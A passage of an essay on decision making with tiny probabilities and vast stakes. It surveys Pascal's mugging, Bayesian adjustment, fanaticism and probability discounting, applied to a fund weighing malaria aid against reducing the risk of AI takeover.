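where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x is the estimate, and e is the standard deviation of its error. The less reliable the estimate, the less it counts. For example, suppose a typical action is worth 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates that a new one is worth 1,000, with a standard deviation of 1,000. The adjusted value is (1 + 0.001) ÷ (1 + 0.000001), or about 1.001. The impressive estimate has made almost no difference.

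Karnofsky applied this to Pascal's mugging, using a prior with a mean of zero and an estimate whose error is as large as the promise. A promise of X is then worth X/(X² + 1), so a promise of 1 is worth 0.5, a promise of 10 about 0.1, and a promise of 1,000 about 0.001. Raising the promise above 1 therefore lowers its value. Better evidence can offset this, but only slowly. A follow-up post by GiveWell considered a second, independent estimate that was equally rough and gave the same answer. This would nearly double the value of the promise of 1,000, to about 0.002. It would take a million such estimates to raise it to 500.

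Toby Ord, who co-wrote the collider paper, agreed in a comment that donors should adjust estimates towards a prior. Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test, for example, will probably score lower on the next. Karnofsky replied that Ord's own paper used a method that the post had rejected. The paper argued that even someone who thought its approach was 90 percent likely to be mistaken should raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in 10 million. The mugger's victim reasons similarly when he grants that the mugger is 99.99 percent likely to be lying, but pays because the remaining 0.01 percent chance is still worth so much. Ord answered that a normal or log-normal distribution was the wrong shape for both the mugging and the catastrophes in his paper.

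A physicist's chance of making a mistake does not fall just because the Earth is at stake, so Ord and colleagues can reasonably hold it fixed. The mugger's victim, however, should not hold the 0.01 percent fixed, because larger promises are less likely to be true.

### How much depends on the prior

Karnofsky's results depend heavily on the normal prior. If actions are worth 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of finding one worth 1,000 has more than 200,000 zeros after the decimal point. Nobody knows enough about what charities or governments can achieve to rule out such an action with that much confidence.

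A heavy-tailed prior makes extreme values rare but not practically impossible. The Cauchy distribution, for example, is also bell-shaped but has much thicker tails. If it is centred on 1 with a scale of 1, about one action in 3,100 is worth more than 1,000. The table shows how each prior changes an estimate of 1,000.

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, Cauchy prior |
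|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.001 | About 2 |
| 100 | 1.1 | About 980 |
| 10 | 11 | About 1,000 |

The normal prior pulls even an estimate accurate to about 1 percent to 11, which is far too large a correction for such precise evidence. The Cauchy prior leaves precise estimates almost unchanged but still removes most of an estimate when the true value could easily be zero.

GiveWell's post also allowed for a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. If the prior is centred on 1, the estimate is 1,000, and each has a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the adjusted median is about 32. The mean is about 119 because a small chance of very high values raises it. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) uses medians in its calculations because extremely fat-tailed distributions give unrealistically high means. However, a fund that maximises expected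 value needs the mean, so it must decide how likely the extreme values are.

If all possible future people count, the raw estimate is that Option B saves 400,000 times as many lives as Option A. Suppose the error is as large as the estimate, and that $1 billion typically does a tenth as much good as Option A, with a spread of the same size. Option B is then worth about a tenth as much as Option A under the normal prior, and about a fifth as much under the Cauchy prior. For the number of future people to make Option B the better choice, the fund would need a much more reliable estimate or a prior with an even thicker tail.

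*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, argues for the claim in its title, and Karnofsky agreed with that claim. He meant the adjustment to count against charities that rely on the size of the stakes without making a strong case for their own impact. The adjustment can also raise an estimate that is lower than the prior, so it is not simply a penalty for working on unusual problems.

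### A penalty on claims of vast influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a prior specifically for the mugger case. If one person decides the fate of N people, a randomly chosen member of the group has only about a 1 in N chance of being that person. Before seeing any evidence, people should therefore assign a probability of about 1/N to the claim that their own choice will decide the fate of N people. The mugger then gains nothing by naming a larger number.

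Eliezer Yudkowsky described the drawback in his 2013 essay *Pascal's Muggle*. A mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) for five dollars. When the victim refuses, the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers. The victim still has to refuse, because no human experience could provide enough evidence to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. It would always be more likely that the victim's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to produce the experience.

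Someone who applied the penalty would also have to reject good science. In Yudkowsky's example, a physicist discovers simple equations that perfectly fit all the telescope data on dark energy. But the equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, which would give people on Earth influence over all those lives. The penalty would therefore require the conclusion that the equations were wrong, however well they fit the data.

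The penalty still lets people respond to evidence in a limited way. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the probability that he is honest rises from 1/N to a billion/N. With N lives at stake, paying the five dollars would save a billion lives in expectation, so the victim should pay while remaining virtually certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky found this suspicious but had no better proposal. He said if the sky really opened, he would question his prior instead of just updating it. He also wanted to combine Hanson's penalty with one for complexity, because otherwise the expected value of an endless list of such claims could still be infinite.

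Hanson's penalty is far less severe for the numbers in arguments about AI takeover. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If 10 quadrillion more will follow, a person chosen at random has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of living early enough to influence whether the rest exist. Ordinary evidence, such as the absence of any civilisation older than ours, can easily overcome these odds. Yudkowsky made the same point about a future with 10^80 centuries of life, where overcoming the penalty would take about 226 bits of evidence, the amount in 226 coin tosses. The penalty therefore gives the fund little reason to doubt that it exists at an important time, though the fund still needs evidence that its own project would work.

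Sceptics might add that most people who believe they are saving the world are deluded. This is a reasonable starting point, but Yudkowsky objects to treating it as final. If the people running a project had to treat any evidence of its success as a possible delusion, they could never find out that they were right.

### Refusing to use a probability

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that no correction can make these estimates good enough for governments to use. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there has been nothing like extinction by AI. Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones because they understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the forecasts as guesses because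 they have neither data nor theory behind them.

A forecaster's record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never goes below 1 percent. If they forecast different events, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent confident of the other one scoring better under a common scoring rule. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough by my calculation, but that is still far more than a forecaster is likely to make. The scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

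Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is political. A government that restricts people's freedom should be able to justify this to them, and a guess is a weak justification. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1 percent risk seems to call for drastic measures such as stopping AI development, and they see a similarity to Pascal's wager in this reasoning. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, such as making society more resilient.

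But a government that refuses to use a probability estimate still has to decide what to do. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price illustrates this with the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to choose whether to launch. Price argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with whatever rough and contested probabilities they have.

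The same is true of the fund. If it counts only living people and chooses Option A, it is acting as though the $1 billion would lower the probability of a deadly takeover by less than about 3 in 100,000. The choice is no better supported if the fund declines to write that number down. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that they say restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to know if the risk is so uncertain. The reader also thought that policies should work well whether the risk is high or negligible.

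I think these replies show that governments cannot set the probability aside, but they do not answer the political objection. An official who has to act on a guess still owes people an explanation of where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so their argument does not imply that a private fund should stop estimating the probability.

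### Ranges instead of single numbers

A range can show how much of an estimate is ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of the sides, one with a star and two blank. Between one and four of the six sides must have stars, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, the strength of the evidence in favour, and the upper figure Plausibility, what remains after removing the evidence against. A person who had to give one number might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that number would not show that half the die is unknown.

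Experts who give the same probability of an AI catastrophe may similarly mean very different things. One who says 25 percent might have strong evidence on both sides, with a Belief and a Plausibility of 25 percent. Another, also giving 25 percent, might have hardly any evidence, with a Belief of 0.1 percent and a Plausibility of 99.7 percent. Lohn suggests asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately.

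This still requires judgement. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent confident that there will be a catastrophe. If they assign the remaining 85 and 80 percent to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule combines their views into a single figure of 4.2 percent, while another gives a range of 3 to 32 percent. If the remainder instead represents ignorance, both rules give a range of 32 to 100 percent. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming.

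Another approach is to spread the probability over many possible levels of risk. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI and finds it more likely than not that the risk is below 3 percent. Bates warns that averages can mislead when the uncertainty is so wide, but expected deaths depend on the average. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 20 percent, the expected number of deaths is the same as for a risk of about 10 percent.

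Suppose the fund can say only that Option B would lower the probability of a deadly takeover by between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Option B then saves between 8,200 and 8.2 million living people in expectation, while Option A saves 250,000. The fund would choose Option A if it judged each option by its worst case, and Option B if it judged each by its best case. If it instead assigned a probability to each end of the range, it would prefer Option B as long as it gave the optimistic end more than about a 3 percent chance of being right. It could therefore decide without a precise estimate, as long as it could tell whether that chance was above or below 3 percent.

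## Why every decision rule has a cost

Suppose the fund has made its best estimates, and Option B comes out ahead only because the calculation multiplies a tiny change in risk by an enormous number of future people. The fund could accept that result or reject the rule that produced it. Philosophers have looked for an otherwise sensible rule that avoids such conclusions, but every candidate so far has consequences that are hard to accept.

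### Fanaticism, stated exactly

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines the thesis in roughly this way:

For any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that getting V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

In the fanaticism thesis, the probability ε and the certain good v are set first, and the prize V only has to be large enough to outweigh them. For someone who maximises expected value, V must be more than v/ε, which is 25 billion lives in the choice between Options A and B, as found earlier. If ε were one in a billion billion instead, V would have to be more than 2.5 × 10^23 lives. No single finite prize is large enough for every probability, so fanaticism differs from Pascal's wager, where the prize is infinite. A fanatic can turn down Option B, because the thesis does not imply that 8.2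 billion lives, or any other particular number, is enough.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, adds a version for losses. In his example, Kayla has a slight cough and skips her mother's birthday party because her grandfather will be there. The cough is probably an allergy, in which case she disappoints her mother for nothing, but she is right to stay away if there is a real chance that it is COVID. Negative fanaticism extends this reasoning without limit. It holds that for any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is a greater loss so bad that accepting the first for certain is better than running that risk of the second. Spending money to prevent a takeover is a choice of this kind. Russell thinks it natural, though not inevitable, to accept both versions or neither.

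### The deathbed tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show what rejecting fanaticism requires. In their example, God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers her 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of winning by 0.999, so each trade looks worth making.

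| Trades made | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | About 50% |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | About 1% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

An hour later she has made 50,000 trades, and she dies that night.

The same reasoning works for any certain good x and any probability p above zero:

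1. Assume that a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight cut in the chance of winning it, and count a cut of 0.1 percent as slight.
2. Some prize x₁ with probability 0.999 is then better than x for certain. Some prize x₂ with probability 0.999² is better than x₁ with probability 0.999, and so on.
3. After enough trades, 0.999ⁿ falls below any positive number. Getting down to 1 in 10^21 takes about 48,000 trades. The sequence therefore reaches p in a finite number of steps, if necessary with a smaller cut at the end.
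4. Assume also that "better than" is transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. The last gamble is then better than the first, which means that some prize with probability p is better than x for certain.

Since x and p could be anything, this conclusion is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. The woman can avoid it only by giving up one of the two assumptions.

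If she refuses a trade, she is timid. She turns down a slightly smaller chance of a prize ten times as large, and would do so even if the prize were a trillion times as large. If she instead prefers each ticket to the one before, but the first to the last, her preferences are not transitive. The devil can then return the original ticket in exchange for an hour of her extra year and repeat the trades, taking another hour each time. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this possibility aside and compare the drawbacks of recklessness and timidity.

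Timidity is harder to defend when the prize is other people's lives than when it is extra years of one's own, where the ten-thousandth year might add less than the tenth. Suppose a raffle has a 10 percent chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 people. A timid person might not trade this for a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number, however large. Now suppose a new machine, when activated, saves 10,000 people in 99 percent of cases and 999 in the rest. It is clearly better, because it almost certainly saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. The next machine saves 100,000 or 998 with the same probabilities. After 1,000 such improvements, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody, which is the kind of gamble the timid person refused.

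### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts the reckless conclusion and illustrates it with a case he calls Dyson's Wager. A donor has $2,000, which would certainly save one life if spent on malaria nets. She could instead fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that the physicist Freeman Dyson thought might support minds in the very distant future. The research will almost certainly lead nowhere, but her donation has a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Even if that chance were 1 in 10^100, funding the research would have the higher expected value. This would also be true if the number of possible lives were finite but greater than 10^100.

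Most people find this absurd, as Wilkinson does at first, but he doubts that their intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are a good reason to distrust a feeling that a 1 percent risk is negligible, but they are weaker evidence about a chance of 1 in 10^100, which people could be right to ignore even if they are too quick to ignore larger ones.

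He also argues that people who reject fanaticism have to be inconsistent about scale. Suppose someone would pass up saving one person for certain to take a 1 in a million chance of saving some vast number N, but would rather save 1,000 people for certain than take a 1 in a million chance of saving any number. If both options in the first choice are multiplied by 1,000, she must choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and a 1 in a million chance of saving 1,000 × N. She now takes the certain option, although the two choices differ only in scale.

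She could avoid this by refusing to give up one certain life, or any smaller certain benefit, for a 1 in a million chance of anything. But unless she accepts a sequence of trades like the devil's, there must then be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, where she never prefers a prize at the lower probability to a prize at the higher one, however much better the less likely prize is. For example, she would not prefer saving a billion lives at the lower probability to curing a mild headache at the higher one.

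Wilkinson's next argument, the Egyptology Objection, comes from population ethics. If a good world is one with high average welfare, then whether to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since their lives count towards the average. This seems ridiculous because nothing anyone does now can affect them. People who reject fanaticism face a similar problem. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) gives a small example in which a 20 percent chance stands in for a tiny one. Suppose there are five equally likely theories about the world, which also differ about how many good lives there were in Egypt.

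| Good lives | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Theory 4 | Theory 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Egypt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe option and Egypt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Long shot and Egypt | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Someone who rejects fanaticism prefers the safe option in some choice structured like the first two rows. But in the last two rows, both options have the same chances of a total of 1, 2, 3 or 4 lives, and the long shot has a one in five chance of 1,000 lives where the safe option has a one in five chance of 5. The long shot therefore stochastically dominates the safe option: it is at least as likely to reach any given total and more likely to reach some. Nearly all decision theorists agree that people should choose a dominant option. So this person should take the safe option if she knows Egypt's history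 and the long shot if she is uncertain about it in this way, which means she may need to learn about Egypt's history before deciding whether to buy malaria nets.

Remote facts may sometimes matter, however. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) imagines that a black hole will wipe out life on Earth in fifty years and that people can build only one of two spacecraft. One design works if the universe is vast and full of other civilisations, and the other works if humans are alone. Both theories are equally likely, and each person has the same chance of survival with either design. Building the one that works if humans are alone avoids the outcome in which the universe has no intelligent life left. That choice still seems reasonable, even though it depends on distant civilisations that nobody can affect.

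### Why fanaticism leads to paradoxes

The most obvious objection to fanaticism is that it would permit people to risk too much. If humanity could have hundreds of millions of peaceful and happy years for certain, a fanatic would give them up for a gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of some even better future and immediate extinction otherwise. Wilkinson would reply that this reaction is another unreliable intuition. But fanatics also face more formal difficulties with gambles that have infinitely many possible prizes, like the St Petersburg game.

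Beckstead and Thomas show how to construct such a gamble from fanaticism alone, without assuming that people maximise expected utility. For any prize x₀, fanaticism implies that there is a prize x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x₀ for certain, a prize x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. Let G be a gamble that pays x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. G is at least as good as the 1/4 chance of x₂ alone, which is better than x₁ for certain, and at least as good as the 1/8 chance of x₃ alone, which is better than x₂ for certain. The same holds for every later prize, so G is better than every prize it could pay.

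Whatever a fanatic wins by playing G, she would therefore rather hand it back and play again. Tarsney describes how this could lead her to choose an option that is certain to turn out worse than another available to her. She can play an ordinary version of G or an improved version that pays the next prize up for every sequence of coin tosses. If she chooses the improved version, she can exchange her winnings, once she sees them, for a fresh game with slightly worse prizes than the ordinary version. She knows she would accept the exchange whatever she won, and the ordinary version is better than the fresh game, so she chooses the ordinary version, even though she could have taken the improved one and kept her winnings.

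Fanatics can answer that nobody will ever offer them a game with infinitely many prizes, and that infinity causes trouble for almost every theory. This is a fair reply to the coin story, but it is less convincing as a general defence, because anyone who gives such a game any credence has to decide how much it is worth.

Fanaticism also brings back Pascal's original wager. Suppose a fanatic compares a guaranteed finite good with a chance p of an infinite reward. She already prefers a chance p of some finite reward to the guaranteed good, and the infinite reward is better still. So she must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good. Barrett argues that in practice she would have to devote her life to looking for slight differences in the probability of infinite value, since she can't be certain that infinite value is impossible. A fund that adopted fanaticism to justify preventing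 a takeover might end up funding something else, such as religion or positronium.

### Russell's proof

The Egyptology argument relies on two principles. The first is that people should choose an option that stochastically dominates another. The second, separability, is that adding the same background facts to two options should not change which is better, if the choice doesn't affect those facts. Russell shows that the two principles contradict each other if the number of good lives is all that matters and has no upper limit.

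Suppose a St Petersburg game has prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, in happy lives instead of dollars. Let w be the number of lives it creates. Gamble W creates w lives. Two other gambles, X and Y, also depend on a separate coin toss.

| Gamble | Separate coin lands heads | Separate coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | w | w |
| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2w | 2w |

X creates 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on. The probabilities are the same as W's, but each outcome has one life fewer, so W stochastically dominates X. W dominates Y for the same reason.

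Now suppose that W takes place both on Earth and in a distant galaxy, with the same coin tosses deciding both. By separability, replacing W with X on Earth makes things worse, and then replacing W with Y in the distant galaxy makes things worse again. But X and Y together create 2w lives however the coins land, as the two copies of W did, so the result would have to be worse than the original despite being identical to it.

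Fanatics who count lives without limit have to restrict one of the principles, just as people who reject fanaticism do. Wilkinson also argues, in the Indology Objection, that people who reject fanaticism sometimes make judgements they know they would abandon if they learned more. Russell found that the general principle behind this objection is also inconsistent with fanaticism.

Fanatics can limit their principles to gambles with finitely many outcomes and still use them to support fanaticism. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and thinks all the consistent views are very strange. His proof weakens the Egyptology argument because that argument appealed to the thought that distant lives should *never* matter to an unrelated choice. A fanatic who makes an exception for infinite gambles has to explain why a moderate may not make one for tiny probabilities.

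### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett calls anyone who rejects fanaticism a "moderate". He compares a charity that is certain to save 1,000 lives with research that has a 1 in 10^18 chance of creating 10^27 happy lives. The research would create a billion lives in expectation, but he thinks people should choose the charity and that the arguments for fanaticism give them little reason to change their minds.

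He admits that a moderate must refuse one of the devil's trades, but he compares finding the bad trade to finding the grain whose removal ends a heap of sand. No single grain seems to make that difference, yet anyone who concludes that one grain is a heap has made a mistake somewhere. Similarly, the line between a probability that matters and one that is negligible may be vague. A large enough prize makes up for a slight cut in probability when both probabilities clearly matter, but no prize makes up for a drop from a probability that clearly matters to one that is clearly negligible. A vague line would explain why each trade looks good although the whole sequence looks terrible.

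An exact line does seem arbitrary. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proposed ignoring probabilities below 1 in 144,768, a figure that Barrett finds ridiculous. Treating the line as vague helps explain why the paradox is so persuasive, but the fund still has to decide what to do near the line. If it funds one project and rejects an otherwise identical one with a slightly lower chance of success, calling the line vague does not make the different treatment easier to justify.

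Barrett's answer to the Egyptology argument draws on Russell's proof. Fanatics cannot keep both principles in full either, so he regards the conflict as a problem for everyone. He considers two ways fanatics could try to revive the argument and concludes that each leaves them with little or no reason to prefer their view to some form of moderation. His answer rebuts the charge that moderation is uniquely incoherent, but it does not show which moderate rule is right.

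### A range of permissible attitudes

Tarsney defends permissivism, a position between fanaticism and its opposite. He thinks rational people may differ in how much weight they give to tiny probabilities, as long as they avoid the most general forms of both views.

He argues against fanaticism with the story of the improved game, in which the fanatic chooses an option that is certain to turn out worse. He begins his argument against the opposite extreme by observing that people rarely choose between a certain good and a tiny chance of a great one. If Option B lowers the probability of a deadly takeover from 10 percent to 9.999 percent, survival and extinction are both reasonably likely whatever the fund does, and its choice changes their probabilities only slightly.

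Someone who finds fanaticism absurd will probably want to ignore tiny differences in probability too. They might adopt the rule that a large enough certain improvement, such as saving 1,000 lives, is always better than a small enough shift in probability from a bad outcome to a good one, however good. Tarsney argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that this rule makes rankings circular. To keep the table short, suppose that a shift of one in four counts as small. The table shows four equally likely possibilities, with numbers in thousands of lives saved.

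| Plan | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 | Possibility 3 | Possibility 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fifth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

From a starting point of 1, 2, 3 and 0, the first plan raises the last number from 0 to 4, which affects only one possibility in four. The second plan adds 1 to every number, which is a certain improvement, so the rule favours it over the first. By the same reasoning, the third plan is better than the second, the fourth better than the third, and the fifth better than the fourth. But the fifth plan is the same as the first, so the rule implies that the first plan is better than itself.

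If the rule ignored only shifts of 1 in 100,000 or less, the circle would have 100,000 plans. Nobody is likely to go all the way round it, so the inconsistency does less damage in practice. But a consistent person still can't always choose a certain improvement over a small enough shift in probability, unless some outcome is so good that nothing could make it better.

Tarsney allows a lot of freedom between these limits. A person may maximise expected value for any stakes she is likely to meet, provided she does not intend to go on doing so without limit. She may also give less and less weight to additional good, so that no prize justifies a gamble whose chance of success is low enough. Or she may have no settled preference between some unlikely gambles and some certain goods. In that case she must coordinate her choices so that she doesn't give up one option and later accept something worse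 than it.

Two funds with the same estimates and values could therefore make opposite decisions about an extreme long shot without either being irrational. This freedom is the view's main attraction but also its main weakness, because it gives little help to a fund deciding what to do with $1 billion. Tarsney thinks there is less freedom in practice, because uncertainty about the rest of the world often makes the option with the higher expected value dominant.

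### What the dispute settles about takeover

Russell describes the choice between preventing thousands of malaria cases and slightly reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe as one people already face. Whether fanaticism is true matters in only some versions of this choice. The table compares an expected-value maximiser with a moderate who ignores any change in probability below one in a million and otherwise maximises expected value. The moderate's rule is crude and open to the objection about circles, but it shows where the two sides disagree. The alternative in every row is Option A, which saves 250,000 lives for certain.

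| Reduction in the probability of a deadly takeover | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved | Expected-value maximiser | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 8.2 billion | 410 million | Prevent takeover | Prevent takeover |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.2 billion | 82,000 | Option A | Option A |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 quadrillion | 100 billion | Prevent takeover | Prevent takeover |
| 1 in 10 billion | 8.2 billion | 0.82 | Option A | Option A |
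| 1 in 10 billion | 10 quadrillion | 1 million | Prevent takeover | Option A |

The first row could represent a treaty that halves a 10 percent risk. A person can support it without being a fanatic, just as Kayla can stay at home with a cough without being one. In the second and fourth rows, even the fanatic chooses Option A, because the number of people alive today is too small to make up for the low probability. The two sides disagree only in the last row, where the change in risk is tiny and the case for prevention depends on trillions of people who may never exist.

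A moderate with a higher threshold, such as Buffon's 1 in 10,000, would also reject prevention in the third row. Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 is just low enough to allow it. The fund's choice in that row therefore depends on how high its threshold is, as well as on whether it has one.

Much of the case for a measure like the treaty would hold even if fanaticism were false, so critics are mistaken to call all work on AI takeover fanatical. But if a project can lower the risk by only 1 in 10 billion, and is worth funding only because of the number of future people, its supporters must justify giving such a small change in probability its full weight.

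## Rules that limit the weight of tiny probabilities

The moderate in the last comparison ignored any change in probability below one in a million. Philosophers have proposed more careful rules, which can lead to different choices about the same project. Suppose the fund counts all 10 quadrillion possible future people, so that an expected-value maximiser would choose Option B. Someone who follows one of the other rules may or may not choose it too, often depending on whether they apply the rule to the change the fund makes or to the state of the world afterwards.

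### Treating small probabilities as zero

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli, who had posed the St Petersburg puzzle a year earlier, suggested that people should treat the probability of very unlikely cases as zero. Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 and called it Nicolausian discounting. A person who follows it otherwise maximises expected utility as usual. The mugger can no longer win by raising his offer, because any prize multiplied by zero is zero.

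The rule needs a threshold. Kosonen's interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* explains that Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet used similar reasoning to reach 1 in 144,768. Monton's threshold is 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people may reasonably choose different ones.

| Threshold | Baseline risk of 1 in 100 | Option B's change of 1 in 100,000 | Bostrom's mugger, 1 in 10 quadrillion |
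|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | Counts | Counts | Ignored |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | Counts | Counts | Ignored |

With Buffon's threshold, the fund's choice depends on which probability it tests. Suppose the probability of extinction is 1 percent if the fund chooses Option A and 0.999 percent if it chooses Option B. Both figures are about a hundred times the threshold, so a fund that tests the probability of each outcome rounds neither down. It gives the difference of 1 in 100,000 full weight and chooses Option B. But if the fund tests the probability that its money makes the difference, it rounds 1 in 100,000 down to zero and chooses Option A.

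Philosophers call the first method naive discounting and the second state discounting. The No Difference Argument relies on state discounting. Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to focus on the difference one makes, because what matters is how well things turn out. That view is reasonable, but it does little to answer critics of Option B, who find it Pascalian to spend $1 billion on a change of 1 in 100,000. Naive discounting does nothing to prevent that spending.

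Naive discounting also depends on how finely a person divides the outcomes. Kosonen's example is a catastrophe between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055. If the risk over a century is 1 percent and every hour is equally dangerous, the probability for any one hour is about 1 in 88 million. A person who treated each hour as a separate outcome would ignore them all, and so ignore the whole 1 percent risk. Counting outcomes with the same utility as one outcome would not prevent this in Kosonen's example, because a catastrophe an hour later leaves people an extra hour of life and so has a slightly different utility.

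Dividing outcomes finely can even make a person prefer a clearly worse option. Suppose one project has an even chance of saving 100 people and otherwise saves nobody. A second project also has an even chance of success, but its success could take any of 10,000 equally likely forms, all slightly different in value and all better than saving 100 people. Each form has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so a person using Buffon's threshold would ignore them all and value the second project at nothing. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties would not help, because the rule does not rank the projects as tied.

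*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists other objections to excluding unlikely states. Someone who excludes a state is indifferent between a small risk of it and a much smaller one, and between a risk of a bad outcome and the same risk of a far worse one. They will also refuse any bet on that state. For instance, someone who rounded the chance of a takeover down to zero would not pay a penny for a ticket that paid $1 million at the first signs of a takeover.

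Discounting tiny probabilities is easier to defend as a habit than as a principle. A reader of Kosonen's interview recalled believing as a child that accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion. Without some willingness to ignore unlikely dangers, the reader would have tried hard not to move. People are bad at estimating very small probabilities, so ignoring them may often lead to better decisions than calculating with them. But this reasoning applies only to badly estimated probabilities, so it gives someone with good evidence for a probability of 1 in 100,000 no reason to ignore it.

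### Ignoring the best and worst cases

Tail discounting avoids the problem of dividing outcomes. A person ranks everything that might happen from worst to best, then removes a small amount of probability from each end, say 1 in 10,000. Dividing one outcome into thousands of similar ones makes no difference, because they stay next to each other in the ranking.

Suppose that extinction is the worst possible outcome and has a baseline probability of 1 percent. Removing the worst 1 in 10,000 leaves 0.99 percent. If the fund chooses Option B, the probability of extinction is 0.999 percent, and the same removal leaves 0.989 percent. The difference is still 1 in 100,000, so Option B is worth as much as it was without discounting. Tarsney points out that tail discounting is therefore no less fanatical than maximising expected value when an action slightly changes a risk of ordinary size.

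The result is different for someone with a very low baseline, such as LeCun, whose estimate is below 0.01 percent. If extinction is the worst outcome, the whole risk lies in the tail that the rule ignores, so Option B is worthless. But some outcomes might be worse than extinction, such as a takeover that leaves people alive in permanent misery. If these outcomes have a total probability of at least 0.01 percent, they take up the whole tail, and extinction keeps its full weight however unlikely it is.

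Ignoring the best outcomes because they are improbable can reduce the expected number of future lives. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, a person who gives a lower probability to people settling space, or to the existence of vast numbers of digital minds, would leave those futures out. Kosonen thinks the expected number of future people would still be large enough to justify prioritizing existential risks. The fund can count the 10 quadrillion lives only if a future that long has a probability above the threshold.

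The main problem with tail discounting is that it exposes people to money pumps, which are series of choices that leave a person worse off than they needed to be. Suppose a charity ignores the best 1 in 10,000 of possible outcomes, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that a government will approve its project. If the government does, the charity can choose between saving 100 people for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10 million. After approval, the long shot is worth about 9,000 lives even with the tail ignored, so the charity would choose it. Before approval, the long shot has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, so it falls entirely within the ignored tail and is given no value.

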